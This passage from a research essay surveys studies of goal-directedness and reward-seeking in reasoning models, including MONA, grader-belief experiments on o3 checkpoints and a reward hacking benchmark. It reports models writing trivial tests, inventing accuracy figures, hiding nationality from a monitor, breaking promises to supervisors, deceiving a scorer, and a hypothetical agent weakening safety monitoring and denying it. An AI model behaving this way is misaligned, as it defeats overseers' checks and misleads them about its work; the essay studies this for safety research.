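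More important for the origin of agency, the theorem compares two ways of learning about the same reward. The best policy is the same in both cases, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that supervising steps would produce a less goal-directed model. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in performance between the methods probably comes from the algorithms rather than a fundamental shortage of information. Their result doesn't apply when a judge's approval differs from the true reward, which is the case in which the two methods would train for different objectives.

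They also prove that a different solver can be used to score the steps. That solver takes over after each step, and the reward is the change in its chance of success. These changes again add up to the outcome minus a starting value, so they work as an optimal step reward. Rewarding the chance itself, without subtracting the previous one, could train the model to take more steps than it needs. In the algebra example the three chances add up to 1.8, whereas a model that solved the problem in a single step would get only 1.

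### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed which rewards influence an action. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers, at Google DeepMind, designed it to stop agents from carrying out harmful plans that people can't detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step $i$ that maximises

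$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\big]$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA keeps only the current step:

$$r_i^{\text{immediate}} + r_i^{\text{approval}}$$

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing the action's results, or the method's benefits may be lost. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives such an agent no incentive to influence anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

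The researchers tested MONA in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, writing either kind of test earns 0.9. In the experiment, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

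In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, the correct decision matched nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but stressed how little money an English teacher with the same finances had left over. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

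The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. An agent trained to look far enough ahead first blocked the camera with a box, then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

Both agents in each comparison received the same rewards, including those for individual steps. Their training differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. This is good evidence for the training-objective view, at least about behaviourist wanting over several steps. It also shows that step rewards alone don't stop an agent from scheming for later rewards, since the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received step rewards too.

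The result depended on how the overseer formed its approval. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality again, since its summaries could influence the frozen model. This is unsurprising given Jia and colleagues' theorem, because another solver's success is a good substitute for the outcome. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines more generally how far approval can depend on outcomes before the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

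In MONA's language-model experiments, each step was a whole response, which could contain thousands of tokens of reasoning. Rewarding that response can still teach the model to check its work and backtrack within it. The method therefore restricts a model from pursuing a result across several steps, and its results provide little evidence about whether a model could solve a hard mathematics problem without learning to search.

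### What the restriction costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less of the measured reward almost by definition. Their example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance. When they added errors to the approval in the grid environment, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. It also can't prevent single-step cheating, such as hard-coding the answers to the tests.

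People disagree about how much less capable process supervision would make an AI on long projects. Ryan Greenblatt's idea of training an AI on ratings of each hour's work was meant for six-month projects. He thought the AI would be much less likely to want the project's long-term result than to want the rater's approval or something correlated with it. The ratings would often differ from what would work best, but he was unsure whether this would make the AI much less capable. Training on the results of six-month projects would be very expensive in any case.

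Steven Byrnes examined the same kind of training in 2023, before it was called MONA, and thought its drawbacks could make it impractical for very capable AI. He asked readers to imagine an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge only whether sending it seemed like a good idea. This employee doesn't care whether anyone answers the email. Even human employees who don't care about their company expect to meet their boss next week, so they are never this short-sighted.

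Byrnes's main objection was that the overseer would know too little. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel for its bolts. This might be an excellent idea, but someone who hasn't followed the design can't tell it apart from thousands of similar but useless questions. To recognise it, the overseer might have to redo much of the project. Byrnes expected the problem to be especially bad for actions meant to gather information, which projects constantly need. By the end he doubted that such an AI could get anything significant done, though he worried that his objections might have good answers.

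If Byrnes is right, long projects need someone who understands the situation in detail and chooses actions for their results. This is close to the task-demands view, except that the overseer might do some of this instead of the AI. If Greenblatt is right, the overseer's foresight can be good enough to train the AI without rewarding outcomes, and developers can choose the objective. The answer probably depends on the task. A mathematician can often judge a line of proof by reading it, whereas the value of an email to a supplier depends on months of earlier decisions. Byrnes allowed that process supervision might not have made the AI of 2023 less capable, and might even have made it more capable, because those systems were so poor at working things out for themselves.

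He also doubted that the method would prevent standing goals. To predict what an overseer will approve, a capable AI must form expectations about the future, and those expectations will be correlated with its reward. He therefore thought the AI would probably come to care about some later events, and that training would reinforce this as long as it helped win approval. His argument assumes an AI that learns more like a brain, so it may apply less well to language models.

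### Rewarding good reasoning on hard problems

DeepSeek tried scoring steps while developing R1 but gave it up. Besides the danger that the model would exploit the scorer, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to determine whether a step was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and people couldn't label steps on the scale required. The scores were useful for ranking finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. The paper adds that this failure doesn't show that the method can't produce good reasoning models.

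*VeriGate* (2026) also reports that models trained directly on learned step scores can exploit the scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore replaces the learned scorer with programmed checks on each step. A check can confirm, for example, that a step returns the right type of result. This is harder to fake than a high score from a learned scorer, but a step can pass the check without helping to solve the problem.

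Ten months after R1, DeepSeek had much better results from judging whole proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many proofs have no final answer to check. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The researchers trained a verifier to predict these grades, then used its predictions to reward a second model that wrote proofs.

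A verifier can grade a proof correctly but list flaws that the proof doesn't have. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real, and included the result in the verifier's reward. On a validation set, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work. If its response had the right format, its reward was

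$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ is the model's own grade, and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism. Taking $m$ to be 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training rewards the model more for calling a flawed proof flawed than for calling it correct, and most for finding and repairing the flaw. The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. To get these results, it first wrote 64 proofs of each problem, graded each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

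A developer can therefore train a model to solve very hard problems without rewarding final answers. But this method still resembles outcome reward, because the grade comes at the end and covers the whole proof. The reward also encourages the model to look for its own mistakes and repair them, which is problem-directed search. Shao and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning data, so that earlier training is another possible source of this behaviour.

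Rubrics extend the approach to questions that have no single right answer. A rubric lists weighted criteria, and the model earns more reward for meeting more of them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that the usual reward for a correct answer is a rubric with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps even when the final answer is right. It also reports that rewarding correct answers on some questions and using rubrics on others worked better than either method alone. Like the grades for proofs, a rubric usually applies to a whole response, so it changes what the model has to achieve without making it short-sighted.

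*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (ICML 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on a range of puzzles, rewarding only correct final answers. It measured how much a model's chain of thought affected its final answer, and whether someone who read only the chain of thought could work out what the answer must be. Outcome reward made the models more accurate but didn't reliably improve either measure.

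This complicates the task-demands view, because a model can get better at a task without depending more on the steps it writes down. If the answer would have been the same without a check, the model didn't need to write that check to solve the problem. The puzzles may have been easy enough for the models to solve partly in their internal activations, and harder problems might make them rely more on written steps.

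A small amount of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning could improve both properties, and so could adding them to the reward. Models trained with the combined reward were as accurate as those trained on outcomes alone, but their reasoning had more effect on their answers. At least on these puzzles, then, changing the objective changed how models reasoned without changing their accuracy, which supports part of the training-objective view. However, the combined reward still included the outcome, and reasoning that has more effect on the answer isn't less goal-directed.

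### The comparison still needed

None of these experiments compared the goal-directedness of process-trained and outcome-trained models that were equally good at hard problems. Farquhar and colleagues came closest, since their agents received the same rewards, but they measured specific kinds of cheating, and their agents differed in how well they did the tasks. Uesato and colleagues trained one model on judgements of steps and another on estimates of success, and the two were almost equally accurate. They measured how often the models made errors, but not how often they checked their work, changed approach or persisted after a failure.

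A good start would be to repeat that comparison with a modern base model and count these behaviours. The problems would have to be hard enough to need search. The judges would have to grade each step without knowing the final answer, and give credit for noticing and repairing a mistake, because otherwise the labels could suppress backtracking.

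## Whether models pursue the score, the task or something beyond both

How often a model checks its work shows how hard it tries, but not what it is trying to achieve. Two models might debug a program with equal persistence, one to make the program work and the other to make its tests pass. An observer could tell them apart only if the tests had a flaw, because only the second model would have a reason to exploit it.

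Such flaws help separate the views, because a problem's difficulty can't by itself explain why a model would prefer a high score that leaves the problem unsolved. The obvious candidate is the reward used in its training. A model might also pursue something that neither its instructions nor its grader asked for, which would be closer to a standing goal.

### What a reward teaches

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Similarly, a person might prefer the pleasure of eating pizza to the pizza itself.

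Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The button played no part in the robot's decisions, so the training hasn't taught the robot to seek the button. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it may have a reason not to press it, since doing so would train the robot to pursue button presses instead of clearing up rubbish.

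Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. The same holds for reasoning models, since GRPO gives two correct attempts at the same question the same weight, whether the chain of thought is about the theorem or about pleasing the grader. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that the reward signal leaves a model's motivations largely undetermined.

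Turner mentioned two complications that matter for reasoning models. The first is that when training covers many kinds of task, each task reinforces its own skills, but all of them might reinforce thinking about reward. This is close to Christiano's reason for expecting models to want reward. The second is that Turner's analysis didn't cover training that starts from a pretrained language model. He has since acknowledged that such a model already knows what reward is, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward if the model has them. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

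Turner argues that the spread of reward hacking doesn't refute him, as many people thought, because the term covers two different behaviours. A model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to satisfy a specification, which doesn't show that it cares about the reward signal. When Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner would accept that he was wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

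This defence is reasonable, but it does little to weaken the training-objective view, which requires only that the reward shapes what a model treats as success. A model that hard-codes test answers is treating a passed test as success, whether or not it also pursues the score.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, made a related objection to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of settling a mathematical conjecture turns the solar system into computers. He said the story leaves out what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward an AI for every problem it solves, and during training it can only think and has no way to seize resources. It may have learned to solve problems by any means possible, or to solve them by thinking, and its training record would be the same in both cases.

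Ngo was unsure which would happen, but found the narrower goal more natural. Someone who wants a coffee doesn't usually order ten to make sure that one arrives. A reader replied that the two AIs have the same goal and differ in agency, because one considers a wider range of plans. R1-Zero trained under conditions much like those Ngo described, since it could only write text. Agents that train with tools can sometimes open the grader's files or edit the tests, so their training can reinforce methods that weren't available to R1-Zero.

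### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some reasoning models write about their graders. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answers 4. Such examples are hard to interpret because a model may recognise the set-up as a test. Another model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward it for this.

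Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed without putting anything in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a comprehension or a for-loop. They had a language model write thousands of memos, articles and papers from a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second set of documents with the two preferences reversed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, using about 20 million tokens per copy, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

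Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and another party $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$. If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is about 2.2 in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against someone else is essential. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them. The documents also never show a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

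To check the method, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one favouring the grader, one favouring users and one favouring OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the favoured party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training. The check also shows that imitation alone can produce a model that tries to please graders, much as a model distilled from another could learn reward hacking from its teacher's traces.

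They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

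The researchers also tested a more important choice, in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
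| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it give up the task in 91% of attempts, which the difficulty of the task can't explain.

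Choosing a grader's approval over finishing the task comes close to Turner's original definition of a reward optimiser. But the documents also drew attention to honesty in general, and the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both sets of documents. The late checkpoint also didn't try to influence the reward signal, so the result doesn't meet Turner's stricter test.

The gap might have grown because late checkpoints made more use of the documents. They mentioned the documents more often in their chains of thought, although every checkpoint could recall the grader's preferences when asked. Højmark and colleagues repeated the style analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. This check is weak for the early checkpoint, because it kept at most 1.1% of the responses on each of ten sets of tasks. Differences in reasoning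 length didn't account for the growth. The researchers haven't yet ruled out that graders are just more closely associated with programming than users or executives are. They could test this by setting the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide.

The study covers one training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. It has no version of o3 without outcome training, since even the earliest checkpoint came from partway through the run. Reward-seeking grew during the run, which is good evidence that continued outcome training increased it, but the study can't show whether a model that reached the same ability by imitation would seek reward less, or not at all.

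The researchers also measured two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to pass programming tests, without checking how they passed. Both learned to edit the test files. For the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The unmodified models were already reasoning models, so they too had had outcome training. A more useful control would be the same training with test files that the models couldn't edit. If reward-seeking then grew much less, the flaw in the reward would matter more than outcome reward itself.

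### Shortcuts on easy and hard tasks

If difficulty alone made models pursue scores, equally capable models should take about the same shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. The instructions didn't mention evaluation. Each job had an honest solution, but a model could also read files meant for the grader, invent intermediate results or alter the code that measured its performance. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, with the typical number of tool calls rising from 12 to 23.

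| Model | Tasks solved | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |

V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly with supervised fine-tuning, so it is the closest these studies come to a control without outcome training. The two models solved similar shares of the tasks, but R1-Zero took shortcuts over twenty times as often as V3. Even on the harder tasks, V3 took shortcuts less than a third as often as R1-Zero did on the standard ones.

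This supports the training-objective view, but the two models differ in more than their reward. R1-Zero never had the instruction-following training that makes an ordinary assistant respect a user's unstated wishes. Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks and was at least as successful as o3. Thaman groups it with models for which reinforcement learning is one part of broader safety and helpfulness training. Outcome reward therefore doesn't inevitably make a model pursue the score. However, a researcher behind the o3 study guesses in a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* that reward-centred motives now outweigh differences in developers' character training.

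All 13 models also took more shortcuts on the harder tasks, but the tasks didn't require them. When Thaman protected the grader's files and tightened the checks, shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Difficulty seems to have made shortcuts more likely, and the models' training strongly affected how often they took them.

Difficulty can have the same effect during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that an exploit that fools the grader on a hard problem is often the only attempt in its group to earn a reward. In a group of 16 attempts, GRPO weights that exploit almost four times as heavily as it would on an easier problem where seven honest attempts also succeed. Training on hard problems can therefore make a model more likely to cheat, but only if the model tries the cheat and the grader accepts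 it. The paper cites a grader with many known flaws that a model in training never exploited. The effect therefore also depends on what the model already tends to try, which depends partly on pretraining.

Some of the shortcuts Thaman recorded may also reflect ambiguous instructions. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log. It found an index that the grader used and copied them from there, which gave the user a correct answer by a method the instructions hadn't ruled out. In another, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Both count as shortcuts, but only in the second run did the model clearly pursue the score instead of the task. Models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts,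 often on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient.

### Aims that don't come from the instructions

A reasoning model can also pursue its assigned task and still be drawn towards something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on text mazes. The model saw the whole maze and chose one move at a time. In the smallest mazes, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the route to the goal rather than to a familiar layout.

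When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its poor moves took it closer to the key. If two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions did not reward collecting keys, so this is a small example of the kind of aim that the pretraining view predicts.

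The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activations. Before the model began to reason, one probe could identify the contents of about 75% of the squares. Among moves that were wrong for the real maze, 58% on average were right for the maze the probe had decoded. Many mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

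Another probe, used after the model had reasoned, predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The probe was best at predicting the next five moves in order when it used activations from before the reasoning, with 7.3% accuracy compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move clearer and the longer plan less clear. But editing the activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so the model may not use the particular map and plan that the probes found.

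This is good evidence of problem-directed search with some internal planning behind it. The study tested only one model, with no base model or imitation-trained model for comparison, so it can't show where the planning came from.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether a trained aim survives a change of instructions. They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, rewarding one for complying with harmful requests and the other four, respectively, for recommending a safe option, a risky option, an immediate reward and a later one. Each copy trained on fewer than 240 questions. In each of ten rounds, it wrote 16 responses to every question, and the update favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest.

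At test time, Howe and Carroll gave each copy written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned. As training went on, the copies increasingly disobeyed these principles while arguing that their choices complied. For example, a model trained to play safe was given principles that required it to seek the highest possible payoff and accept risk. It chose the guaranteed option anyway and argued that certainty was the highest potential reward. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. Another language model rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rating rose during training, although the judge also flagged a good deal of reasoning as motivated in responses that did follow the principles.

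The questions were easy, so the demands of the task can't explain why the models held on to their choices. Since the trained preferences persisted when the instructions changed, these models meet part of the definition of a standing goal. But they may have learned only a habit of picking one kind of answer to one kind of question. The experiment didn't test whether they would overcome obstacles to bring about a safe outcome.

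The test prompts also encouraged some of the rationalisation. In every setting except harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked the model to state its own preference first and then explain how that choice fulfilled the principles, even where the two seemed to conflict. They found less motivated reasoning when they asked the model only to work through the principles, but the amount still increased with training.

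They compared the trained model with Llama before this training. Without a copy that learned the same preferences by imitation, they can't tell whether reward made the preferences unusually persistent. They cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning on harmful responses also led reasoning models to play down dangers, so outcome reward is probably not necessary for this effect. Training a model firmly towards one answer, by any method, and then asking for another may be enough.

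### Motives in a real incident

Agents on real systems have gone further than the models in these experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, wrote in a summary that the agents already had a way to cheat and spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

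If the training-objective view is right, one would expect models rewarded for passing checks in thousands of environments to behave this way. The agents tried to satisfy the scorer, as the late o3 checkpoint seems to have done. Their attempts to deceive it are also closer than hard-coded test answers to what Turner said would change his mind. But this was a single evaluation, and it doesn't show that the agents would reliably choose a score over a completed task elsewhere.

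The days of coordinated effort fit the task-demands view, since Soares expected such persistence from any system able to finish long projects. The agents' target is harder to explain on this view, unless they took a passing score to be the task. That is possible, because in an evaluation about breaking into systems, an agent might reasonably be unsure which systems are out of bounds.

Another explanation, from the pretraining view, is that the agents were playing a role. Human writing contains many stories about hackers who break rules to win and AI systems that will do anything for reward. A model that has read these stories and sees itself as a clever AI may act them out, which is one reason Turner now takes reward optimisers more seriously. Role-play could also explain some of the o3 checkpoints' behaviour, but all four came from the same pretrained model, so a full account would also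 have to explain why outcome training made the role stronger. Turner suggests training a model on text that doesn't discuss AI to test whether it still comes to seek reward.

An agent's motives would be even harder to determine without an obvious score, for example if it took a routine instruction as permission to weaken its developer's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

The agent might have been too persistent and treated the monitoring as one more obstacle to get round. That would be behaviourist wanting within a single task, which is compatible with both the task-demands view and the training-objective view. A loosely worded instruction might explain much of it. The false denial would be harder to explain as persistence, because it would do nothing for the user's task. The agent might have been trying to look successful to whoever was judging the work, mistaken about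 what it had done, or imitating how people behave when caught.

Researchers could narrow these possibilities by running such a case many times with small changes. If agents left the monitoring alone once the instructions clearly told them not to weaken it, ambiguity would be the most likely cause. If they left it alone only when they believed a grader would check, they would be pursuing the score. If they kept weakening it after the task had ended, when doing so could no longer help with the task or the score, that would be much stronger evidence of a standing goal than anything in the Hugging Face incident.
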